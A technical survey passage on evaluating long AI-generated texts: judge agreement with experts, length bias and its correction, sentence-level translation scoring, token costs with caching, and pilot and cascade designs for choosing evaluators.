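An evaluator may agree less with people on long summaries because it judges them less well, because the human ratings are less reliable, or because the summaries vary less in quality. Planting errors in the same summaries can help to distinguish these causes. An experimenter could take short and long summaries that careful raters had accepted, insert one false clause into some copies and a matched true clause into others, and have the evaluator check both. If it detects the false clauses equally well at every length without rejecting more of the true ones, unreliable ratings or a narrower range of quality become the more likely explanation. If detection gets worse as length increases, the evaluator is at least partly responsible.

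The test can't show how much an error should lower a summary's score, because that depends on what readers care about. It also provides little evidence about natural errors in finished reports of many thousands of tokens, so benchmarks such as the one by Chen and colleagues are still necessary.

None of these experiments used planted omissions. Tang and colleagues came closest by having models summarize shortened documents, but the labels came from an overlap metric. A cleaner test would start with two copies of a good summary of a lawsuit, then delete the sentence about the settlement from one and a sentence of similar length about a minor detail from the other. An evaluator of coverage should rate the copy that keeps the settlement higher, however long the case file is.

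## Longer outputs: agreement with experts and preference for length

LongJudgeBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests how well LLM judges agree with experts on six collections of finished texts, including reports, surveys and stories. The last column shows how their accuracy changed from the shortest quarter of each collection to the longest.

| Collection | Texts | Mean tokens | Expert judgment | Accuracy as length rises |
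|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports | 18,013 | Scores | Highest in the second quarter |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports | 10,131 | Scores | Falls |
| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer science topics | 28,758 | Rankings | Falls |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 263 pairs of creative texts | 3,509 | Preferences | No decline |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked answers | 3,053 | Correct or not | Falls |
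| MA | 90 comparisons of medical reviews | 4,764 | Preferences | No clear trend |

For every collection except VerifyBench, a judge is right about a pair of texts if it prefers the one the experts preferred. Chen and colleagues tested seven models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, which makes eight judges. They gave each judge the texts alone, with a scoring rubric, with reference material, and with both, in turn. Qwen3-Max with references had the best average accuracy, 67.4%, and the mean over all 32 combinations was 56.4%. The test included no models from Anthropic or Google, and its newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.2, so the results don't show how well the best current judges would do.

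The best average depends heavily on VerifyBench, where the reference contains the right answer. References raised mean accuracy there from 55% to 82%. They raised Qwen3-Max's overall average by 9.5 points, but by 5.4 points with VerifyBench excluded.

### How ties and failed judgments affect the accuracies

A judge gets credit for a tie only if the experts also tied, so a judge that gives many equal scores can fall well below 50% without ordering texts badly. On RealDeepResearch, with no rubric or reference, GPT-4o-mini was right on 35% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 44%. But GPT-4o-mini's scores had the highest Spearman correlation with the experts' scores of all eight judges (0.35, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash).

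Chen and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, from which the number of ties can be estimated. If the experts' scores never tied, GPT-4o-mini tied about half of the pairs and ordered roughly 70% of the rest correctly, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash tied about a quarter and ordered roughly 60% of the rest correctly. The comparison with guessing therefore understates the performance of judges that score texts separately. The rule could also by itself make agreement decline with length, if judges give equal scores to long reports more often.

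Chen and colleagues also count a judgment as wrong if the prompt overflowed the context window or the model refused to answer. Overflow happened mainly in prompts with references and rubrics, so this rule may make those aids look less useful than they are. The rule should matter less for the length comparison, which used neither aid.

Some of the low figures have a cause other than ties and failures. With a rubric and references, GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts on 20% of pairs for the content quality of SurGE surveys, and its Spearman correlation was −0.40. Ties and failures wouldn't normally produce such a negative correlation. The model may have reversed the ranking scale, on which 1 is best.

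### What the length quarters compare

For the length comparison, Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. They sorted each collection by length and divided it into four equal groups. Where the judge compared a pair of texts, they used the average length of the two. Because each collection was divided separately, a "long" VerifyBench answer can be shorter than a "short" research report.

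The decline on SurGE probably has more to do with which texts the judges compared than with length. Each topic has four surveys: one by human authors (23,419 tokens on average), two by elaborate automated systems (47,028 and 42,429) and one by a simple baseline (2,156). A pair made up of the human survey and the baseline averages about 12,800 tokens, while a pair made up of the two automated surveys averages about 44,700. The shortest quarter of pairs must therefore mostly match a human survey with a very short one, and the longest quarter must mostly match surveys by two similar systems. Choosing between similar systems is presumably harder, even for a judge that reads long texts perfectly.

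VerifyBench has a similar problem because, without a reference, the judge has to work out the answer itself, and harder questions tend to have longer solutions. The decline on RealDeepResearch is more convincing because each of its 40 tasks has 16 reports, which gives 4,800 pairs, but ties also matter most in this collection.

The other patterns rest on less data. DeepResearch Bench has about 75 pairs per quarter, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 6 points. All four judges did best in the second quarter, but they judged the same pairs, so the four results aren't independent. MA has only 22 or 23 distinct comparisons per quarter. The results support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that "longer is worse" is too simple, but they don't show how much a given judge's accuracy falls when the same kind of text gets longer.

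### A long report that missed the question

Two cases show how a long text can mislead a judge. In the first, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst in the chemistry program Gaussian when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the program's commands, other software and general background, but had only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, and the human raters gave it 5.87. In the second, the same judge gave 8.85 to a report of about 14,000 tokens that confused two streaming technologies, and the raters gave it 5.37.

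Chen and colleagues say the judge in the first case mistook "surface richness" for a real answer. That's a fair reading of the report, but we can't tell from two selected cases whether length caused the high scores. If Qwen3-Max scores most reports about three points above the raters, long or short, the gaps in these two cases are normal.

Length bias and falling accuracy are separate problems. A judge that chooses at random on long texts loses accuracy without favouring them. Accuracy can also stay the same in every quarter despite a strong length bias, if the judge always picks the longer text and experts prefer the longer text equally often in each quarter. The quarters group pairs by average length, but length bias depends on the difference in length within a pair, so comparing accuracy across quarters can't detect it. Huang and colleagues' planted-error pairs had nearly equal lengths,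 so GPT-4o's decline on them was a loss of accuracy rather than length bias.

### Testing for length bias when fuller answers may be better

A correlation between an evaluator's scores and length doesn't prove bias, because people may also prefer longer texts, often for good reasons. The test has to compare texts that people rated equally. A regression does this by fitting

evaluator score = a + b × human rating + c × length.

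The coefficient c is the number of points the evaluator adds per unit of length when the human rating stays the same. Here is an invented example:

| Text | Length, words | Human rating | Evaluator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 200 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 400 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 400 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 600 | 6 | 7 |
| F | 600 | 8 | 9 |

The evaluator is biased toward longer texts, even though its scores correlate highly with the human ratings (0.94). Its scores rise by 1 point per 100 words, while the human ratings rise by 0.5. With length in hundreds of words, the regression gives a = −2, b = 1 and c = 0.5, so half of the increase in the evaluator's scores is bias. For example, people gave texts B and E a 6, but the evaluator scored E, which is 400 words longer, two points higher.

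An analysis of real data needs many more texts and a confidence interval for c. Noise in the human ratings is a less obvious problem. Suppose length has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, and an evaluator measures true quality perfectly. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the regression will still show a bonus of 0.37 standard deviations of score for each standard deviation of length. The noisy ratings don't fully control for quality, so the length coefficient includes some of quality's effect. Averaging three raters' scores reduces the false bonus to 0.21, and averaging nine reduces it to 0.09.

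An alternative is to subtract the human rating from the evaluator's score and regress the difference on length. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates this on simulated ratings of 120 short written requests, with a known length bias built into the language models' scores. The averaged model scores correlated at 0.88 with the human ratings and passed the usual tests of agreement, but the regression still found a bonus of 0.23 points on a 0-to-5 scale for every 9.5 extra words (one standard deviation).

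Random error in the human ratings doesn't create a false length bonus in this version, but the result can be distorted if people and evaluators use the scale differently. If the evaluator in the example ignored length and scored every text as 3 plus half the human rating, the regression would show a penalty of 0.25 points per 100 words. Running both regressions is a useful check, because the other one is distorted by noisy ratings rather than by a compressed scale.

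*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models how graders choose between two texts. It predicts each choice from the difference in length, with a separate slope for each human or automatic grader. A steeper slope for the automatic judge than for the humans is evidence of length bias. The demonstration also uses simulated data. *Play Favorites* (2025) fits a regression to real ratings, with human scores as the reference and a length term for each judge, and finds that the judges' scores rise with length.

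LongJudgeBench is of limited use for such tests. The creative texts in each pair have similar lengths, so a preference for length can hardly affect the results. The SurGE surveys vary greatly in length, but each of the four sources has its own typical length, so a preference for long surveys would be hard to distinguish from a preference for the systems that wrote them.

### Judges that reward length less than people do

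In a recent test on school essays, human scores correlated far more strongly with length than the models' scores did. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open models score 1,000 essays with a median length of 340 words. Spearman's correlation with length was 0.73 for the human scores and 0.42 for the median model. On a six-point scale, the median model's scores were 0.52 points higher than the human scores for the shortest fifth of essays and 0.78 points lower for the longest fifth.

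The models gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for the human raters, which could explain their apparent bias against long essays. Long essays usually had high human scores, so a model that avoids high scores will underrate them even if length itself does not affect its scores. The median model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the human scores. Together with the two length correlations, this implies a bonus of only about 0.07 standard deviations per standard deviation of length among essays with the same human score. The median model therefore appears to have almost no length bias in the sense of the first regression. Its scores follow length only loosely because they follow the human scores only loosely.

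Rangel and Davalos found that length alone predicted the human scores better than any of the 18 models. They used 100 human-scored essays to set the length boundaries between scores, then tested those boundaries on the remaining essays. Weighted κ with the human scores was 0.69 for length and 0.60 for the best model without calibration. Combining length with the average of the three best models gave 0.76.

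Those human scores may not be a good standard. Rangel and Davalos point out that models that give length less weight may be closer to the scoring rubric. They advise against using length to score essays when the decision matters, but recommend reporting a length-only baseline to show how much of an evaluator's agreement with human scores could be explained by length alone.

The direction of the difference also depends on the collection. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports similar figures for Llama-3.1-70B on essays from the same source, with length correlations of 0.71 for people and 0.47 for the model. On another collection, ELLIPSE, the model had the higher correlation, at 0.33 compared with 0.18 for people. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's length bias once and assume it applies to other tasks and raters.

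Results for short chatbot answers are mixed too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where answers average about 194 tokens, and found a verbosity bias of at most 0.01 in each. The study warns against generalising beyond its single rubric and its way of measuring length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates useful length from padding. When one answer was a truncated version of the other, five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. When the longer answer contained filler, Claude and GPT-4o penalised it, while other judges still favoured length. Testing a judge on both kinds of pair is a simple way to check whether it rewards content or just length.

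Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, drew the same distinction for an older version of GPT-4. When they repeated its answer three times, the longer text lost to the original more often than it won. Long answers full of unrelated detail also lost, but answers written in response to a request for comprehensive detail won. The judge's preferences apparently depended more on information than on length. These results don't show how it would treat a 10,000-token report with a lot of accurate but irrelevant information, as in the Gaussian case.

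### Correcting summary metrics for length

Older metrics favour length for more mechanical reasons. *Length Does Matter* (Guo and Vosoughi, 2023) tested 14 summary metrics on news, how-to articles and Reddit posts, grouping summaries by the lengths of the source and the reference. Most of the metrics gave higher scores to longer summaries. To check whether this was because longer summaries were better, Guo and Vosoughi shuffled the summaries and scored each against a reference for a different text. For the how-to articles, moving a summary up by ten percentiles in length raised ROUGE-1 by 1.43 points out of 100 with the right references and by 0.86 with the wrong ones, so much of the effect was unrelated to content. BERTScore, however, fell as the shuffled summaries got longer.

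To correct the scores, they trained a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables depend on one another. It estimates the average score for a given summarisation model, source length, reference length and summary length. The adjusted score is

s(adjusted) = s − α × s × (ŝ(g) − ŝ(r))/ŝ(g),

where s is the original score, ŝ(g) is the expected score at the summary's actual length, and ŝ(r) is the expected score if the summary were as long as the reference. The factor α sets how much of the difference to remove. If a summary scores 0.40 and the expected scores are 0.36 and 0.30, full correction (α = 1) lowers its score to 0.33, and α = ¼ lowers it to 0.38.

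Guo and Vosoughi tested this on 14 summarisers from SummEval by comparing the metrics' rankings with human ratings of coherence. With α = ¼, the best of nine values, Kendall's τ rose by 0.1 on average. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so this amounts to putting four or five more pairs in the right order. They chose α on the same systems, which probably makes the gain look larger than it would be on new ones. Coherence is also a favourable test for the correction, because a short summary can be coherent while leaving out most of the source. The result doesn't show that the correction would improve agreement on coverage.

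### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known length correction for LLM judges. The original AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers, also from GPT-4 Turbo. Its results were easy to manipulate. When GPT-4 Turbo was also the chatbot being evaluated, asking it for concise answers lowered its win rate from 50% to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

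The correction predicts the judge's choice with a logistic regression:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(d/σ) + instruction term).

Here d is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function makes each extra word count for less as the difference grows. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. If φ is 0.8, the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer, and the other terms are zero, then the model's win rate would be about 65% before the correction and 50% after it.

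With the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same requests for concise and detailed answers. The correction also raised the Spearman correlation with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The correction created a new way to inflate the win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the good ones whose length was close to the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to length, so correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) later found that one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the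 requested length changed.

Hu and colleagues avoided the regression by comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. This method makes no assumption about how length affects the judge, but it requires baseline answers at many lengths. Writing and judging these baselines would be expensive for reports of thousands of tokens.

### When the adjustment hardly changes anything

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, checked whether length could explain how well two small local judges agreed with nine human raters on 300 short answers. Holding length constant changed Llama-3-8B's correlation with the human ratings from 0.275 to 0.265, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.340 to 0.364. The answers averaged 130 characters, about a sentence or two, so the result provides very little evidence about long texts.

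This check is also easy to misread as a test for bias. The length-controlled (partial) correlation is

(r(EH) − r(EL) × r(HL)) / √[(1 − r(EL)²)(1 − r(HL)²)],

where E is the evaluator's score, H the human rating and L the length. In the six-text example, the three correlations are 0.94, 0.85 and 0.63, and the result is exactly 1. The calculation removes the evaluator's length bias before measuring agreement, so the evaluator looks perfect. It shows how much agreement remains among texts of equal length, but a developer comparing a system that writes short reports with one that writes long reports will still be misled by the bias.

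Some current evaluations adjust scores for length as a precaution. *NoeVera* (2026) fitted rubric scores to the logarithm of length and recalculated them for a common length of 1,240 words. The adjustment changed scores by less than 0.01 and did not change any rankings. The study also kept the unadjusted scores, which is good practice because the choice of correction then can't hide anything.

### When a length correction removes real quality

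If longer texts are longer partly because they contain more of what readers need, removing everything associated with length also removes some of that quality. In the six-text example, subtracting 0.5 points for every 100 words above the average length, and adding 0.5 for every 100 below it, makes the evaluator's scores match the human ratings exactly. Using the full slope of 1 point per 100 words gives scores of 5, 7, 5, 7, 5 and 7, and lowers the correlation with the human ratings from 0.94 to 0.77. A developer who looked only at evaluator scores and length would choose this larger correction.

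For the school essays, removing the part of the median model's scores that length can predict would lower its correlation with the human scores from 0.53 to about 0.25. That is a serious loss if the goal is to predict the human scores. If the raters gave too much credit for length, some of the lost agreement was only agreement with that bias, but it would take better human ratings to show how much.

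AlpacaEval's correction involves a similar risk because its regression contains no human ratings. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more useful information, φ includes that advantage and the correction removes it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the correction assumes the user wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long. This is sensible when a chatbot pads its replies, but less so when one research report is longer than another because it answers all five parts of a question rather than three. Guo and Vosoughi likewise warn that readers of legal and medical summaries may accept extra length in return for completeness.

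Correcting scores for length is safest when the task sets a length, or when human ratings show that the evaluator rewards length more than people do. For coverage, giving every system the same word limit is usually better than correcting scores afterwards, because each system then has to select what to include. If there is no word limit, the developer should estimate the evaluator's length bias from texts with human ratings and remove only that bias.

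### Scoring a long translation sentence by sentence

Another way to evaluate long outputs is to judge a short piece at a time. This suits translation because almost every sentence of the translation should correspond to something in the source. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEGALE, a method that does this with existing trained metrics such as COMET, which reads at most 512 tokens from each text.

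The method splits the translation into sentences, then uses embeddings to align them with the source sentences. One source sentence can match several sentences in the translation, and several source sentences can match one. The metric scores each matched group, and the document's score is the average. Any sentence without a match gets the worst possible score, whether it is a source sentence the translator left out or a sentence the translator made up. For example, if nine source sentences have translations that score 0.85 and a tenth has none, the document scores 0.765. The method also reports the share of unmatched sentences.

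The hardest part of alignment is deciding when a sentence has no match. The aligner applies a penalty for leaving a sentence unmatched, and it will pair unrelated sentences if the penalty is too high or reject good pairs if it is too low. SEGALE starts with a high penalty and lowers it in steps until the number of unmatched sentences jumps, then returns to the previous value.

Wang and colleagues tested SEGALE on human-rated translations from a 2024 competition, both in their original form and with three artificial changes. The table gives Kendall's τ between COMET's document scores and the human ratings, averaged over three language pairs. The older aligner, mwerSegmenter, matches sentences by their words instead of their meaning.

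| Test | Correct alignment | SEGALE | Older aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.287 |
| Translation has extra sentences | 0.385 | 0.353 | 0.351 |
| Translation has missing sentences | 0.352 | 0.349 | 0.218 |
| Source sentences merged | 0.310 | 0.307 | 0.261 |

SEGALE does almost as well as the correct alignment except when there are extra sentences, and it does much better than the older aligner when sentences are missing. In that test it still missed many of the gaps, finding that 5.8% of sentences had no match when the true figure was 10%.

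The test's design favours SEGALE in two ways. The human score for a document was the average of its segments' ratings, which is also how SEGALE calculates its score. For sentences without a match, the researchers assigned the worst human rating themselves, using the same rule as SEGALE. The changes also widened the range of quality, which tends to raise correlations. The test therefore shows that SEGALE can recover the alignment well enough to reproduce averaged sentence ratings, but not that it agrees with readers who rate a whole book.

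In the book-length test, seven open models translated a Chinese novel in pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Quality dropped sharply for most models at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, largely because they left out or added sentences. At 4,000 tokens, one model wrote a summary instead of a translation. The models are now old. Humans did not rate these translations, so the test shows what the method can detect in a long text but not how accurate its scores are.

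SEGALE can't detect problems that only appear across sentences. If a translator calls a character by one name in chapter 2 and another in chapter 20, both sentences may score well. The same goes for a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, or a change of tone halfway through the book. Wang and colleagues note that their metrics don't use information that spans sentences, that the raters had no instructions to consider it, and that their tests didn't include translations that rearrange content. The penalty for a missing sentence is also fixed, regardless of how important the sentence is.

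The method doesn't transfer directly to summaries, because a good summary leaves most source sentences unmatched, and alignment can't show which of those sentences the summary should have covered.

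## Choosing what the evaluator reads on a fixed token budget

A developer who judges a candidate one sentence at a time still has to decide how much of the source to send with each sentence. The source has S tokens, and the candidate has M sentences of c tokens each. A search retrieves R tokens of the source for each sentence, and every call includes I tokens of instructions. In the example, S = 10,000, M = 20, c = 25 and R = 300.

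| What the evaluator reads | Input tokens | Example, no instructions | Example, 300 tokens of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole source, one call | I + S + Mc | 10,500 | 10,800 |
| Whole source, one call per sentence | M(I + S + c) | 200,500 | 206,500 |
| Retrieved passages, one call per sentence | M(I + R + c) | 6,500 | 12,500 |

The second design uses about 19 times as many tokens as the first because it sends the source 20 times. Retrieval uses the fewest input tokens only when the instructions are shorter than about 210 tokens; with longer instructions, one call with the whole source uses fewer. A scoring guide that describes every point on a five-point scale can easily exceed that length. No such formula covers an agent that decides what to read, so a developer has to measure its token use in trial runs.

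### Caching, batches and output

Prompt caching makes the second design much cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the opening part of a prompt, and later calls that begin with the same text reuse it at a lower price. The source therefore has to come before the sentence in the prompt. OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens for ordinary input, $10 for writing text to the cache for 30 minutes, and $0.40 for reading it back. Batch processing, in which the developer waits longer for the results, halves the price. The table gives the input cost per candidate, excluding instructions.

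| Design | Standard price | Source cached | Batch, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole source, one call | $0.084 | – | $0.042 |
| Whole source, one call per sentence | $1.604 | $0.180 | $0.802 |
| Retrieved passages, one call per sentence | $0.052 | – | $0.026 |

With caching, the second design costs about twice as much as a single call instead of 19 times as much. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same input price but cheaper cache reads, at $0.20 per million tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). If cache writes cost 1.25 times the input price, the standard rate in Anthropic's *Pricing*, the $0.180 cost falls to $0.142.

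Caching can also make reading the whole source cheaper than retrieval when several systems have summarised the same document. Suppose the judge reads the 10,000-token source once for each of 12 systems' summaries. The first call writes the source to the cache and the other 11 read it from there, so the average input cost at OpenAI's prices is $0.016 per summary, less than a third of the cost of retrieval. Caching saves little on retrieval because the retrieved passages differ from sentence to sentence.

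These savings depend on the order of the calls. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the provider stores the text only after the first response begins. If all 20 calls go out at once, each may be charged the higher price for writing to the cache, which would bring the total to about $2.00, more than without caching. The developer can avoid this by sending one call, waiting for its response to begin, and then sending the rest. The caching and batch discounts can be combined, but a batch may outlast the usual five-minute cache. Anthropic's *Batch processing* therefore recommends the one-hour cache, which costs twice the input price to write.

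Very long sources can cost more per token. OpenAI doubles the input price of *GPT-6 Astra* for the whole request once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, so a prompt of 270,000 tokens costs $2.70 and one of 280,000 costs $5.60. Anthropic's recent models have no such surcharge for prompts of up to a million tokens.

Output can affect the total cost more than any of these choices, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. If the judge writes 200 tokens about each of the 20 sentences, the output costs $0.16 in every design. Retrieval then reduces the total by only 13%, from $0.244 for one call with the whole source to $0.212. Switching to a cheaper model may save more than shortening the extract. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra, so its input cost for the whole source is $0.021, less than half of Astra's input cost with retrieval.

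### Comparing judges by agreement and cost

The cheapest design is worth using only if its verdicts agree with people's. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both cost and human agreement for every judge considered. DocScope is a benchmark of 1,124 questions about 273 PDF documents, which average 51 pages. A model must answer each question, mark the page regions that contain the evidence, and state the relevant facts. An LLM judge then checks each part of the response. The table shows the judges' agreement with human labels (Cohen's κ) and their cost per 1,000 questions.

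| Judge | Regions | Facts | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63, $6.65 | 0.77, $16.10 | 0.93, $1.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82, $13.20 | 0.79, $32.10 | 0.93, $3.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.73, $13.20 | 0.78, $31.50 | 0.93, $4.11 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.79, $0.89 | 0.88, $2.09 | 0.95, $0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | 0.78, $0.83 | 0.92, $0.05 |

The expensive judges were often no better than the cheaper ones. Qwen3.6-Plus agreed best with the human labels on facts, at about a fifteenth of the cost of GPT-5.5. The best judge and the cheapest differed by two verdicts out of 150 on final answers.

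Feng and colleagues chose GPT-5.5 to judge regions, although it cost 15 times as much as Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-5.5 was 89.5% accurate and Qwen3.6-Plus 87.9%, a difference of three verdicts out of 190. They also compared the judges with simple formulas that measure how much the marked regions overlap and cost almost nothing to compute. By Kendall's τ, Qwen3.6-Plus beat the formulas by slightly more than GPT-5.5 did, and GPT-5.4 did worse than the formulas. Any comparison of paid judges should include a cheap baseline of this kind.

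For facts, they also tested whether Qwen3.6-Plus could judge several items in one prompt. This cut the cost from $2.09 to $1.50 but lowered κ from 0.88 to 0.83. They suspect items in the same prompt interfere with one another. This is a reason to test whether one call for all 20 sentences gives the same verdicts as 20 separate calls, even when both include the whole source.

The DocScope costs don't apply to judging summaries of long documents, because people had already marked the evidence and the judge read a single page or a list of facts rather than the whole document. The costs are an example of how to compare judges, but they don't show how much of the source a judge needs to read.

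Wu and colleagues reported the cost of evaluation with different amounts of source text. For relevance on arXiv, their best extract of under 1,024 tokens gave a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings at $0.04 per summary, compared with 0.58 at $0.15 for the full paper. That looks like a good trade, although they chose the extract using the same ratings they used to calculate the correlation.

In a larger comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) collected verdicts on 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion. Over nine sets of short texts, the decision model Jev cost six cents in total, and three LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much. Jev's accuracy differed significantly from an LLM judge's in only 8 of 27 comparisons, and was higher in four of those. With the LLM judges, judging one criterion per call cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as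 judging all the criteria together. Asking one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, for more reasoning roughly doubled its cost. The texts rated on graded scales had at most 1,114 words, so the study can't show whether Jev would be as accurate on long reports.

### A pilot for choosing the reading condition

Before comparing token use, the developer should choose the criterion and the evidence needed to judge it. Coverage requires the whole source or a fixed checklist rather than retrieval based on the summary's own sentences, however few tokens retrieval uses. The developer should also decide beforehand whether the human label will be a percentage or a yes-or-no verdict, and how to combine sentence scores.

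The next step is to collect human ratings of summaries in which source length and summary length vary independently. One workable design is to have current summarisers write a short and a long summary of each of 30 short and 30 long sources, which gives 120 summaries in four equal groups. The raters need access to the whole source, not just retrieved passages.

Thirty summaries per group are enough to detect a serious failure but not a small decline. An observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.79 with 30 independent summaries and 0.46 to 0.71 with 100.

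Extra summaries of the same document add less information than summaries of new documents, because a source that is hard to judge affects the results for all its summaries. For an average such as accuracy, n summaries are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where m is the number of summaries per source and ρ is the correlation between results for the same source. If ρ is 0.3, the 204 GovReport summaries rated by Koh and colleagues, 12 for each of 17 reports, are equivalent to about 47 independent ones. Two summaries for each of 102 reports would be equivalent to about 157.

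In the pilot, tokens are a small expense compared with human rating. If three people each check 20 clauses per summary for 120 summaries, the rating takes about 82 hours in total, at the median of 41 seconds per clause that Krishna and colleagues recorded. Judging the same summaries in all three ways from the first table, with caching and 200 tokens of output per sentence, costs less than $100 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, so it makes sense to run every reading condition on every pilot summary and save tokens later. For 100,000 summaries, the input alone would cost $5,200 with retrieval, $8,400 with one whole-source call each, and $18,000 with a cached source and one call per sentence.

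The comparison should still include only a few conditions, because the best result among many is partly due to chance. A reasonable list is the whole source, retrieved passages, the opening of the source cut to the same length as those passages, and the whole source with a cheaper model. A score based on length alone is a useful baseline and uses no tokens.

The developer then chooses a condition on one half of the sources and confirms the result on the other half. All summaries of a source must stay in the same half, or the confirmation will include documents that influenced the choice. Rao and Callison-Burch's results show how much testing a choice on the data used to make it can overstate performance. They combined Jev with LLM judges, using a confidence threshold to decide which judge's verdict to use. When they chose and tested the threshold on the same answers to health questions, the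 combination beat the best single judge by 2.0 points. When they chose it on one half and tested it on the other, the gain fell to 1.5 points. On a set of dialogue turns, the same change increased the combination's loss from 5.2 points to 7.3.

To check whether agreement differs between two conditions, the developer can resample the sources. In each round, the developer draws sources at random with replacement, keeps all the summaries of each source drawn, and recalculates the difference in agreement. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of these differences gives a confidence interval for the true difference.

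The results should include agreement for each length group with an interval, the length coefficient from a regression on human ratings, the cost including output, and the number of failed calls. They should also include accuracy calculated two ways, counting failed calls as wrong, as Chen and colleagues did, and excluding them, as Rao and Callison-Burch did.

### A cheap reading first, then the whole source

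A cascade gives every item to an evaluator that uses few tokens and passes only the uncertain ones to an evaluator that uses more. Here the first evaluator would read retrieved passages and the second would read the whole source. The average token use per item is the tokens for the first reading plus the share of items passed on times the tokens for the second.

For long candidates, a cascade that checks sentences against retrieved passages and then rechecks the uncertain ones against the whole source can use more tokens than reading the whole source once. In the example, retrieval uses 6,500 tokens and a single whole-source call uses 10,500. If 5% of sentences are uncertain, independently of one another, 64% of 20-sentence summaries will contain at least one. Rechecking a summary's uncertain sentences together in one whole-source call brings the average total to about 12,900 tokens. The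 cascade uses fewer tokens than the single call only if fewer than about 2.5% of sentences are uncertain. It makes more sense when the alternative is one whole-source call per sentence, where it cuts the total from 200,500 tokens to about 16,500, or when the second stage uses a much more expensive model.

The threshold for passing on a verdict should come from human labels. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe a way to set it for judges that choose between two answers. The user picks a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, α, and a small probability, δ, that the guarantee will fail. Starting with a very strict threshold, the method takes the n labelled verdicts whose confidence is above it, counts the k that disagree with the human label, and computes an upper bound on the true disagreement rate:

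R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

It then lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last value before the bound exceeds α. Suppose α and δ are both 10%. If 12 of 200 confident verdicts (6%) disagree with the human labels, the bound is 8.8% and the threshold is acceptable. If 3 of 50 disagree, the observed rate is also 6%, but the bound is 12.9%, so the threshold fails.

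Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with 500 labelled pairs for setting the thresholds and a target of 90% agreement. Their cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 met it in only 47.5% when they chose its threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without the bound. To keep the guarantee, the cascade gave a verdict on only 55.7% of pairs. Someone has to judge the rest, because leaving them out would bias a comparison of systems if one system's summaries are harder to judge. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the approach to choosing among several candidates. Its method first finds a shortlist that very probably contains the one people prefer, then picks from the shortlist or declines to choose.

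The method also needs a good measure of confidence. The probability GPT-4 gave its own verdicts was too high, differing from its actual rate of agreement with humans by about 20 points on average. Jung and colleagues reduced the gap to 4 points by prompting the model five times, each time with example judgments from a different annotator, and averaging the results. This is practical for Reddit posts, but with long sources, five calls per judgment, each with several worked examples, would use more tokens than the cascade saves.

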